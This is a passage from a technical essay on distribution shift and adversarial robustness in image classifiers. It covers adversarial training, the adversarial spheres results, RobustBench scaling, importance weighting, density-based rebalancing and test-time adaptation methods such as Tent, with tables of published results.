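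minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

Here θ denotes the network's weights, δ is the list of pixel changes and ε is the limit on their size. Researchers usually measure size by the largest change to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or by the square root of the sum of squared changes (the ℓ2 norm). The usual ℓ∞ limits are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop looks for a harmful δ, usually by projected gradient descent (PGD), and the outer loop updates the weights:

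1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
2. If this takes the image outside the permitted ball around the original, move it back to the edge.
3. Repeat both steps a few times.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

Every inner step requires another pass through the network. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that this makes training 3 to 30 times slower.

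The inner loop may miss the worst change, but for a linear classifier with two classes the solution is exact. The attacker shifts every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, so the margin m falls to

m − ε Σ|wⱼ|

Adversarial training then minimises the average of log(1 + e^−(m − εΣ|wⱼ|)). In the example above, the absolute weights add up to 100, so training subtracts 0.03 × 100 = 3 from every image's margin. If a pixel's value averages μ in one class and −μ in the other, giving it a weight of w adds μ|w| to the average margin. The attack subtracts ε|w|, so the pixel is worth using only if μ is larger than ε.

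### Errors on the data distribution itself

One hypothesis is that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they lie outside the thin region of pixel space that photographs occupy. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018) tested this on artificial data for which the region is known exactly. The data points are distributed uniformly on each of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point belongs to.

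A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers attacked it with a version of PGD that returned the point to its own sphere after every step, so the altered point was still a valid example of its class and as probable as any other. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

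A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1

where z is a rotated copy of the input. The boundary separates the spheres perfectly if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. After training on one million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million new points, but most of its 500 values of α were outside this range (325 according to the text of the paper, 394 according to a figure caption). A random point is spread over all 500 directions, so the errors in α average out. The network misclassifies points that lie mostly along one bad axis, but these are so rare that random testing would almost never turn one up.

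With 50 million training points, the same network learned a perfect boundary. In another run, Gilmer and colleagues started from weights that classified every point correctly and continued training with cross-entropy. After 1,000 steps, the average loss had fallen, but they could find adversarial examples again. Minimising the average loss had introduced errors on extremely rare points, which larger margins on typical points can outweigh in the average.

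They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier. If it labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, then the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions. For n = 500, this is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.21 at an error rate of one in a million, so making 10,000 times fewer errors only doubles the distance. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any given equator. Even if all the errors sit together in a cap around one pole, the cap reaches almost to the equator and is therefore close to most points. Sixty trained networks with three different designs all came close to the limit, which means that only fewer errors could have made them much more robust.

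Real images allow more robustness. For MNIST, the researchers constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images, with an average distance of 6.59 from an image to the nearest error. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3, so its error rate doesn't make it unavoidably that vulnerable. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) attributes the difference to how widely each class is spread, because robust classifiers become possible when each class is concentrated in a small region, as classes of photographs presumably are.

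### Predictive patterns that people don't use

The spheres support the reading that adversarial examples are defects of the fit. On another reading, classifiers use patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the main evidence for this second reading, an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. In a simplified version, an experimenter alters pictures of birds until a classifier labels them "bicycle", and vice versa, then trains a new network on the altered pictures with those labels. Every training label looks wrong to a person, yet the new network does well on ordinary pictures of birds and bicycles. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to recognise real birds and bicycles. Adversarial examples made for one network are also often misclassified by others, sometimes with the same wrong label, which would be surprising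 if each network had its own accidental defects.

To see what adversarial training does to such patterns, suppose one input describes an object's shape and averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second. Another 10,000 inputs are faint patterns that average +0.01 in the first class and −0.01 in the second. All the inputs have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Rule | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy when an attacker changes every input by 0.03 | Accuracy if the faint patterns disappear |
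|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 84% | 83% | 84% |
| Faint patterns only | 84% | 2% | 50% |
| Both | 92% | 23% | 76% |

ERM selects the rule that uses both. Adversarial training with ε = 0.03 gives the faint patterns no weight, because 0.01 is less than 0.03. This lowers ordinary accuracy by eight points, and would lower it by the same amount on new images in which the patterns are still reliable. It raises accuracy by eight points on images without the patterns. Robustness to tiny changes therefore helps with a natural shift only if the shift disrupts the same patterns as the attack.

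Both readings can be right, and the essay attributes most adversarial examples to a combination of fragile features and high-dimensional geometry. It also describes an experiment in which Guy Gaziv and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks with larger changes, of ℓ2 size up to 30. (Two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart.) The altered images also changed the answers of people who saw them for up to 0.8 seconds, but random changes of size 30 did not. This suggests that adversarial training makes networks rely more on features that people use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and 17 others, argues that a robust network does not necessarily categorise images as people do.

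### Bringing in the data distribution

The standard objective makes little use of the data distribution. It uses a ball of the same size around every training image and treats all directions alike, although most directions only add faint static that no camera would record and only a few lead to other plausible photographs.

On the spheres, a method that used the distribution did much better. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) starts from the fact that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always about √2 times the radius apart, or 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. The method links every pair of points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above 1.41, which joins the points on the inner sphere into a single dense cluster and leaves those on the outer sphere isolated. Moving a new point slightly doesn't change this structure,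 so the method gives a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data. Adversarial training of standard networks on the same task is extremely difficult in high dimensions.

Nobody has such a formula for photographs, so a learned model must replace it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains a model of one kind of natural variation, such as snow, and the inner loop searches for the most harmful variation this model can produce. In experiments on shifted data, classifiers trained this way improved on the baselines by nearly 25%. In one test, they were trained on images of street signs with little or no snow or haze and tested on images with more. The developer must know which kind of variation to expect and have examples of it.

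A simpler way to use the distribution is to train on extra images from a generative model, such as a diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images step by step, and can then turn pure noise into new images that resemble their training set. Each generated image is the centre of another ball, in a region where the model estimates the density to be high. The extra images matter more for adversarial training than for ERM, because fitting a whole ball around each image takes more data than fitting the image alone.

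RobustBench is a public leaderboard that records robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack. It uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table lists CIFAR-10 entries that all use the WideResNet-70-16 network, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on the changes to each image.

| Extra training images | Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
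| None | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Real images | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million generated, better diffusion model | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The first two rows come from the same paper, but the other rows use different training recipes, so the images may not account for all of the gains. The last row uses half as many generated images as the row above it but has a much better result. That fits the finding in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that poor synthetic images limit the benefit of using more of them. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports further gains in both kinds of accuracy from using the diffusion model's internal representations as well as its images.

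### How far scale can go

The best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is 73.7%, achieved by a larger network trained with 300 million generated images. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.7%. An ordinary network on the leaderboard has an accuracy of 94.8% on unaltered images and a robust accuracy of 0%, while an adversarially trained network from 2018 had a robust accuracy of 44.0%. These robust accuracies are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them. For example, one entry had a robust accuracy of 75.3% under AutoAttack, but a more specialised attack reduced it to 73.1%.

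*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of provably robust networks, still lists the 74% result as the state of the art. Training that network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The scaling law fitted in the work that produced the network predicts a plateau at about 90%, which would take around 10³⁰ operations to reach, a billion times as many. The plateau is below 100% partly because some of the permitted changes produce images that also fool people.

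In their ImageNet experiments, Wang, Li and colleagues used real images from the web instead of generated ones. They saved computation by training first on small images with weak attacks, then briefly on full-sized images with stronger ones. The robust accuracies below are for a 20-step PGD attack with a limit of 4/255.

| Vision transformer | Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
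|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Large | With a larger ImageNet collection, 13 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | With captioned web images, 400 million | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | With captioned web images, 1.3 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Only the data changes between the second and third rows, and robust accuracy rises by 1.4 points. The other steps also involve a larger network, longer training or both. A still larger network, with a billion weights, reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 83.9% ordinary accuracy. This robust accuracy appears to be the highest published for ImageNet, and the previous best was 59.6%. The network was trained only against ℓ∞ changes, but its robust accuracy against ℓ2 changes was 70.4%, 14 points above the previous best.

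These results bear on a 2018 disagreement between two AI safety researchers, which *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that no realistic amount of computing power would remove such errors from networks trained by gradient descent. Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would succeed given enough data and a large enough network. Robust accuracy has kept rising with scale, as Christiano expected, but the 10³⁰ operations required for thumbnails in ten classes lend some support to Yudkowsky's prediction.

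### Robustness to natural shifts

All of these scores are for pixel changes that an attacker chooses within a small ball around each image. On ImageNetV2, which tests a natural shift, resistance to such attacks was almost unrelated to effective robustness.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unmodified images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones, matching the network design where possible.

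| Data set and limit | Average change in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | −7.6 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 | −17.5 points |

These figures are approximate. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources without retraining the networks, and about half of the matches use a related design because no figure existed for the exact one, but all of the ImageNet matches are exact. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, a model with 8.5 points less ImageNet accuracy should score about 9.5 points lower on the new images. Adversarial training would need that much effective robustness to match ordinary training on those images, and it provides almost none there.

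Adversarial training helps more when the natural shift resembles the changes used in training, as with neighbouring video frames, which look nearly identical to people. On the video frames mentioned earlier, the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighed the benefit. But on a second video data set, Taori and colleagues measured an average of 4.9 points of effective robustness and −0.7 points of relative robustness, so the models were almost as accurate on the shifted frames as models trained without adversarial training.

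Adversarial training helps most clearly on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R. The adversarially trained model in the earlier comparison did very well there, and a model trained with AdvProp, which combines ordinary and adversarial images, had the highest accuracy of any model without extra training data (57.8%, 7.5 points above the prediction). This would fit the calculation with faint patterns, since a cartoon of a dog keeps the animal's shape but loses the fine texture of a photograph. ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs that still have those textures, so ignoring them brings no benefit.

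Adversarial training within a small ball does little to discourage a classifier from using the background, because the background is too strong a feature for small changes to hide. In the earlier Waterbirds example, the bird feature was ±1 and the background feature was ±4. An ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 0.5 reduces their magnitudes to 0.5 and 3.5. The background goes from four times as strong as the bird to seven times as strong, so adversarial training can make a classifier rely on the background even more.

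Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied when adversarial perturbations increase or reduce reliance on a spurious feature in a simplified setting. They fitted a linear classifier to data with a core and a spurious feature, perturbed the data to attack that classifier, and trained a second one on the result. Earlier work had found that adversarial training increases reliance on the spurious feature under ℓ2 attacks, and under ℓ∞ attacks if the spurious feature has a larger scale. The new analysis found that ℓ∞ perturbations reduced this reliance over a wide range of conditions when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, they did so only if the core feature was easier to separate. Standard adversarial training gave similar results, but only on synthetic data. The reduction may not extend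 to Waterbirds, where the correlation is strong and the background is probably easier to learn than the core feature.

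## Weighting training examples by the density of the data

Unlike adversarial training, which alters the images and counts them equally, importance weighting changes only how much each image counts. This lets a training set drawn from one distribution substitute for one drawn from another.

### Correcting for a known shift

Suppose the training images have density p(x) and the images the classifier will meet in use have density q(x). The expected loss in use is

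∫ loss(x) q(x) dx = ∫ loss(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · p(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with each loss weighted by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). A developer who knows these weights can therefore estimate the loss under q from training images and train the classifier to minimise that estimate.

Weighting training examples by density requires the labelling rule p(y|x) to be the same in the training and test distributions, as in covariate shift. The training density p(x) must also be above zero wherever the test density q(x) is, so the method can't handle domain shifts that introduce entirely new kinds of images.

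If 900 of 1,000 training images come from region A and 100 from region B, but the classifier will be used equally in both, each image from A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each image from B gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. If the classifier gets 5% of the images from A and 30% of those from B wrong, its ordinary error rate is 7.5% and its weighted error rate is 17.5%, which is the correct figure for equal use in the two regions.

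The price is a noisier estimate, since half of it now depends on 100 images. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

The weighted average is about as reliable as a plain average over 360 images. With 990 images from A and 10 from B, the effective sample size would be only 40.

### Why the weights can lose their effect

Example weights matter most when a model is too simple for the data. A straight line can't fit a curve everywhere, and the weights determine where it fits badly. A network that fits every training example has no such trade-off. As the Waterbirds example showed, giving an image more weight doesn't change the maximum-margin solution.

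Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, with relative class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but for most ratios the effect had vanished after 1,000 passes through the data. Models trained with different weights made the same predictions about as often as models that differed only in their random seed. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of the effect.

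As with group DRO, stopping early or penalising large network weights preserves some of the importance weights' influence. Batch normalisation, which rescales the features inside the network, also helped, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton were wary of relying on the penalty because its strength then determines how much effect the importance weights have, and nobody knows how to set it for that purpose.

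Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the weak effect of importance weights to the shape of the loss. For a large margin m, cross-entropy is close to e⁻ᵐ. Giving an example a weight of 5 then has the same effect as lowering its margin by log 5, or about 1.6, which is negligible once margins reach the hundreds. If the loss falls like 1/m instead, the same weight is equivalent to dividing the margin by 5, which matters however large the margin gets. For linear classifiers, they proved that training with such a loss approaches a solution that depends on the weights.

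They also found that exaggerated weights can work better than the correct ones. When one class has τ times as many examples as the other, under their theorem the rarer class needs a weight of about τ³, which would be about 1,000 for a ratio of 10:1.

The experiments used 2% of the CelebA portraits, and CIFAR-10 cats and dogs in a ratio of 10:1. Both test sets were balanced, the CelebA one across the four groups. The exaggerated weights are the usual weights raised to the power of 2 on CelebA and 1.5 on CIFAR-10.

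| Training | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, new loss | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 79.6% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| Usual weights | 79.3% | 80.7% | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| Exaggerated weights | 78.7% | 82.7% | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| Usual weights, early stopping | 84.9% | 84.0% | 62.5% | 63.4% |
| Exaggerated weights, early stopping | 85.1% | 85.9% | 61.2% | 63.5% |

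The weights did not improve fully trained networks that used cross-entropy, but they helped with the new loss. On CelebA, however, stopping training early helped more than changing the loss, and on CIFAR-10 it helped about as much once the weights were exaggerated.

### Preparing for an unknown test distribution

Importance weighting needs q, and developers often don't know where people will use a classifier. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, ask instead for good performance on every test distribution that is diverse enough. They measure diversity by entropy, H(q) = −∫ q(x) log q(x) dx, which is highest for the uniform distribution u over the whole domain. A distribution counts as diverse if

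H(q) ≥ H(u) − γ

The constant γ limits how concentrated q can be. With γ = 0, only the uniform distribution qualifies. With γ = log 2 ≈ 0.69, q can be uniform over any half of the domain, and as γ grows without limit, q can concentrate on the single input with the highest loss. The objective is to minimise the largest expected loss over all qualifying distributions.

Their main theorem is that, for classifiers with a fixed error rate ε below one half on their training distribution, the worst-case error is lowest when that distribution is uniform.

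The proof depends on the volume of the region where the classifier is wrong, because an adversary who chooses q will put as much probability there as the entropy limit allows. Suppose regions A and B each fill half of the domain. A classifier with a 5% error rate under uniform training is wrong on 5% of the volume. If 90% of the training data come from A, a classifier with the same error rate could make all its mistakes in B, covering half of B, or 25% of the total volume. With γ = 0.69, the worst-case error is 81%, compared with 45% under uniform training.

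A guarantee of 45% is poor, and it gets worse as q is allowed to concentrate on a smaller part of the domain. If q can be uniform over any thousandth of the domain, the guarantee is informative only when the error rate under u is below 0.1%.

The theorem also assumes that training can reach the same error rate on any distribution, although a uniform distribution contains more unusual images and may be harder to learn. It considers the worst classifier with a given error rate, which isn't the one real training picks. Loukas and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't account for the network's inductive bias or the limited size of the training set, and that it is less relevant to anyone who has unlabelled images from the test distribution.

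### Estimating the density of images

Nobody can collect photographs uniformly from the set of all possible photographs, so Loukas and colleagues weight the ones they have by 1/p(x). This requires estimating the density p, which is very hard to do from pixels. If the estimated log-density is off by 0.01 in the same direction for each of an image's 150,528 numbers, the weight is wrong by a factor of about 10^654. Checking the estimate is also difficult because nobody knows the true density, as *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) points out.

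Loukas and colleagues therefore work with the features that a pretrained network computes from each image, which are far fewer than the pixels and describe more of what the image shows. Their procedure, which they call rebalancing, has four steps:

1. Pass every training image through the pretrained network and record its features, if necessary compressing them to between 8 and 256 numbers.
2. Fit a normalising flow to the features. This is a network that transforms the data into normally distributed noise by reversible steps, which makes it possible to calculate a density for each image.
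3. Give each image a weight of 1/p̂(x), where p̂ is the estimated density, and cap the weights at a limit set by a 99% quantile so that a few outliers don't dominate.
4. Train the classifier on the weighted loss.

The cap leaves the weighted data less uniform, but without it the effective sample size could fall to a handful of images.

Using features also changes what "uniform" means, because density depends on the coordinates. Stretching part of the feature space lowers the density there and raises the weights of the examples in it. If the pretrained network represents backgrounds in fine detail and animals coarsely, rebalancing will favour unusual backgrounds over unusual animals. The theorem holds in whichever space the developer chooses, but it doesn't determine which space matches the shifts that will occur.

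### From Gaussian mixtures to wildlife cameras

The first experiments used points in a square, each labelled by which of four randomly placed normal distributions made it most likely. The density of these points is easy to estimate, and the researchers could construct a near-worst test distribution for each classifier. When they drew the training points from a distribution concentrated in the middle of the square, the classifier did badly near the edges. Spreading out the training points and rebalancing each reduced the worst-case error. Rebalancing helped equally at every training-set size they tried, so more data of the same kind was not a substitute for it.

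The best result on real data was on the wildlife camera images from *WILDS*. The table gives scores on images from cameras not used in training, with every species weighted equally and standard deviations across training runs in brackets.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ERM | 31.0 (1.3) |
| CORAL | 32.8 (0.1) |
| Weights that only balance the species | 26.2 (1.4) |
| Rebalancing | 31.5 (1.8) |
| Rebalancing, compressed features | 33.5 (1.0) |
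| Rebalancing, density estimated within each species | 34.9 (1.1) |
| Rebalancing, both changes | 35.5 (0.8) |

The basic method was no better than ERM, and the gain of 4.5 points came only after two refinements. The second also balances the species, but balancing them without the density estimate lowered the score, so the estimate seems to contribute. The score also rose on new pictures from the training cameras, from 47.0 to 49.8, so part of the improvement may come from a better classifier overall.

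Rebalancing made no clear difference on PovertyMap, where the task is to estimate wealth from satellite images of countries absent from training. The estimated densities suggested that many test images lay outside the range of the training data, where weighting can't help.

Coloured MNIST is a strange test for the method because it reverses the link between colour and label, while the method assumes a fixed labelling rule. Rebalancing scored 10.1% on the reversed domain, about the same as ERM. Accuracy rose to 37.0% (± 10.7 points), still worse than guessing, with a combination of compressed features, densities estimated within each class and a preference for networks whose weights had moved least from their starting values. Even exact example weights wouldn't solve the problem, because label noise puts every combination of shape, colour and label into the training set, and making them all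 equally common would remove the shape cue along with the colour cue.

On four more data sets, the flow fitted the features poorly and rebalancing changed little. FMoW is the only image data set among them. Accuracy in its worst region was 33.7% with rebalancing and 32.3% with ERM, with standard deviations of about one point. Loukas and colleagues conclude that rebalancing helps when the density can be estimated reasonably well. Their evidence comes mainly from the artificial task and the wildlife cameras, and they describe their density estimator as brittle.

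### Confidence far from the training data

Where the training set has almost no images, the classifier's output depends on how the network extrapolates. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a ReLU network, the most common kind, can approach 100% confidence far from the training data. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. If all the pixel values are multiplied by a growing number α, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gaps between the class scores grow linearly with α. With two classes, a lead of 2 points means 88% confidence. At ten times the distance, the lead is about 20 points and the confidence is almost 100%.

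Real images can't go that far because pixel values have a maximum. So the researchers scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then moved every pixel back into the valid range. Networks trained on four standard data sets were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of these images.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found nearly the opposite on more natural shifts. Across eight data sets, including the cartoons of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, predictions moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. For cross-entropy, that constant is close to the frequency of each label in the training set, which is the best prediction possible without seeing the image. Unfamiliar images tended to match the patterns in the network's weights less well, so their features shrank from layer to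 layer until the constants that each layer adds mostly determined the output.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different inputs. Multiplying the pixels by a large number makes the features larger, whereas turning a photograph into a sketch tends to make them smaller. Kang and colleagues report exceptions, such as adversarial examples.

### Penalising the volume of the known classes

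A forum post, *Open-Category Classification*, proposes to make caution part of the training objective. It adds the answer "unknown" to the list of labels, and a penalty on the volume of input space given to the known classes:

minimise: loss + λ · complexity + g(V)

Here V is the share of the input space that the classifier assigns to known classes, and g rescales this tiny fraction so that it is large enough to affect the objective. The volume term shrinks the region assigned to each class towards its training examples, and the complexity term stops that region from shrinking to isolated points.

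The penalty is closely related to density. The smallest region that contains 95% of the cat pictures is the one where the density of cat pictures exceeds some threshold. The penalty would thus push the classifier towards that region without first estimating the density, but V is difficult to measure because random images rarely land in any class that fits its images tightly. The post suggests searching for the edges of each class in a compressed feature space, though the computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of features. It reports no experiments and leaves even a test on a very small input space to future work.

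Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) tested a method with an extra class in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. The extra class's score is a weighted sum of the squares of the network's features, with positive weights. The ordinary class scores depend on the features themselves, so the extra class always has the highest score when the features are large enough. The researchers trained this class on 300,000 miscellaneous images instead of measuring volume.

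The table shows the share of unfamiliar inputs that each method accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The scaled noise is random pixels multiplied by 10,000. The other columns show averages over six test sets, most of which contain real images.

| Method | Scaled noise | Other inputs, CIFAR-10 network | Other inputs, CIFAR-100 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
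| Density estimate on the network's features | 0% | 38.0% | 66.0% |
| Ordinary extra class | 20% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Extra class with squared features | 0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

Squaring the features helped with the scaled noise but not with valid images, where an ordinary extra class trained on the same miscellaneous pictures did equally well. The density estimate rejected all the scaled noise but accepted many of the other unfamiliar inputs.

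The volume penalty and the extra class are designed for OOD detection and can work against OOD generalisation. For example, a photo of a cow on a beach lies in a low-density region, so rebalancing gives it more weight and pushes the classifier to label it correctly. A volume penalty instead encourages the classifier to label the same photo "unknown".

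## Learning from unlabelled images of the new distribution

Unlabelled images from a new distribution can help set the weights for importance weighting. They also show how the new images group together, and several objectives use this grouping to place the boundary between classes.

### Boundaries in sparse regions

The cluster assumption is that each class forms one or more dense clusters in feature space, with few images between clusters. If this is true, a decision boundary should run through a sparse region, because a boundary that cuts through a cluster gives different labels to very similar images. Unlabelled images are enough to find the sparse regions.

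Entropy minimisation builds this assumption into training. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is:

H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the predicted probability of class c. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 at even odds, 0.33 when one class gets 90%, and 0.06 when it gets 99%. The objective adds the average entropy over m unlabelled images x′ to the usual loss:

minimise (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ · (1/m) Σ H(f(x′ⱼ))

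Predictions are least certain near the decision boundary, so the added term is large when the boundary passes through a region with many unlabelled images. Lowering the term pushes the boundary towards regions with few images, as Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) note in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*.

A small example shows when this works. Suppose a classifier separates two classes using a single number x. In training, class A has mean −1 and class B has mean +1, both with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a boundary at 0 gives an error rate of 0.6%. A new camera then adds a constant to every value. The classifier gives class B a probability of σ(4(x − t)), where σ is the logistic function and t is the boundary. Starting from t = 0, gradient descent changes only t to lower the average entropy of the predictions on the new images.

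| Constant added | New centres of A and B | Error before | Where the boundary goes | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.2 and 1.8 | 15% | 0.8, midway between the clusters | 0.6% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 and 2.2 | 35% | Below both clusters | 50% |

The boundary moves away from the densest part of the nearest cluster. After a shift of 0.8, most of class A is still on the correct side, so the boundary moves up into the gap. After a shift of 1.2, most of class A is on the wrong side, so the boundary moves down until the classifier labels everything B with high confidence. This solution has almost no entropy after either shift. The only reason gradient descent doesn't reach it after the smaller shift is that the boundary starts on the correct side of the cluster's centre.

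The boundary can also end up in the wrong gap. Images of cows and camels, each on grass and on sand, might form four clusters, with the widest gap between grass and sand. A classifier that relies on the background would then be confident about nearly every image, including the cows on sand that it wrongly labels as camels, so minimising entropy would not correct it.

### Adapting while the classifier is in use

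Entropy minimisation doesn't require the original training data, so a hospital can apply it to a classifier it has bought. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Tent*. Their method changes only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each channel (one of the features that a layer computes). It repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of new images and compute each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ over the batch, replacing the values stored during training.
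2. Turn each channel value x into γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where γ and β are numbers learned in training.
3. Predict the labels and compute the average entropy of the predictions.
4. Adjust γ and β by one step of gradient descent to lower the entropy, and use the new values for the next batch.

The parameters that Tent adjusts make up less than 1% of the network's total. Tent freezes the other weights to avoid overfitting and collapse, as *MixTTA* (2026) explains. Tent also adapts to whole batches, because minimising entropy on a single image would push all the probability onto the class the network already favours, whether or not that class is correct.

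The table gives error rates at the strongest level of corruption. The last row is for a classifier trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

| Test images | No adaptation | New μ and σ only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, after training on SVHN | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |

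Most of the gain on corrupted images comes from recomputing the means and standard deviations rather than from minimising entropy. On CIFAR-10, recomputing them accounts for 23.5 of the 26.5 percentage points gained. On ImageNet-C, entropy minimisation lowered the error from 49.9% to 44.0%, compared with 47.4% for the best of the special training methods that Wang and colleagues list.

In the opposite direction, from MNIST to house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. A method that trained on both data sets had an error of 38.7%. The unadapted classifier already misclassified most house numbers, so this failure resembles the shift of 1.2 in the example, where greater confidence reinforced the mistakes.

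### Small and unbalanced batches

Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 or 128 shuffled images, so each batch contained a mixture of classes. A wildlife camera might instead record fifty deer in a row, and the mix of classes in a batch affects the normalisation. Suppose a channel is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. In a balanced batch, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so normalisation changes nothing. If 90% of the batch are cats, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so a cat's value becomes 0.33 and a dog's becomes −3. If all of them are cats, every value becomes 0 and the channel no longer carries any information.

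Small batches have the same problem by chance. A random batch of four images from two equally common classes contains only one class an eighth of the time. The entropy step can then worsen the problem by making the distorted predictions more confident and carrying the change over to the next batch.

In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that older adaptation methods often collapse when images of the same class arrive together. One remedy is to learn only from predictions whose entropy is below a threshold, as does EATA, a successor to Tent described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023). *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) raises the possibility that such filtering mainly prevents adaptation of the network, which then behaves much as if only μ and σ had changed.

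Another remedy is to ask for a few labels. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) requests one label in at most half of the batches, or about one image in 128. It selects batches with many confident predictions, and in each one requests a label for the image whose prediction has moved furthest from the network's recent average. On ImageNet-K, a shifted version of ImageNet, its error was 57.2%, slightly lower than the 58.0% to 58.2% of three methods that used one to three labels in every batch.

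### What drives the gains for CLIP

CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, so it can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. Huang and colleagues ran more than 20 methods for adapting CLIP in a shared codebase. The table shows average accuracy on four natural shifts (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch), on ten specialised data sets such as flowers and aircraft, and on corrupted images.

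| Method | What it uses or changes | Natural shifts | Specialised sets | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | Nothing | 57.2% | 63.8% | 25.5% |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 57.6% | 64.3% | 26.9% |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers, with selected images | 57.9% | 64.3% | 35.0% |
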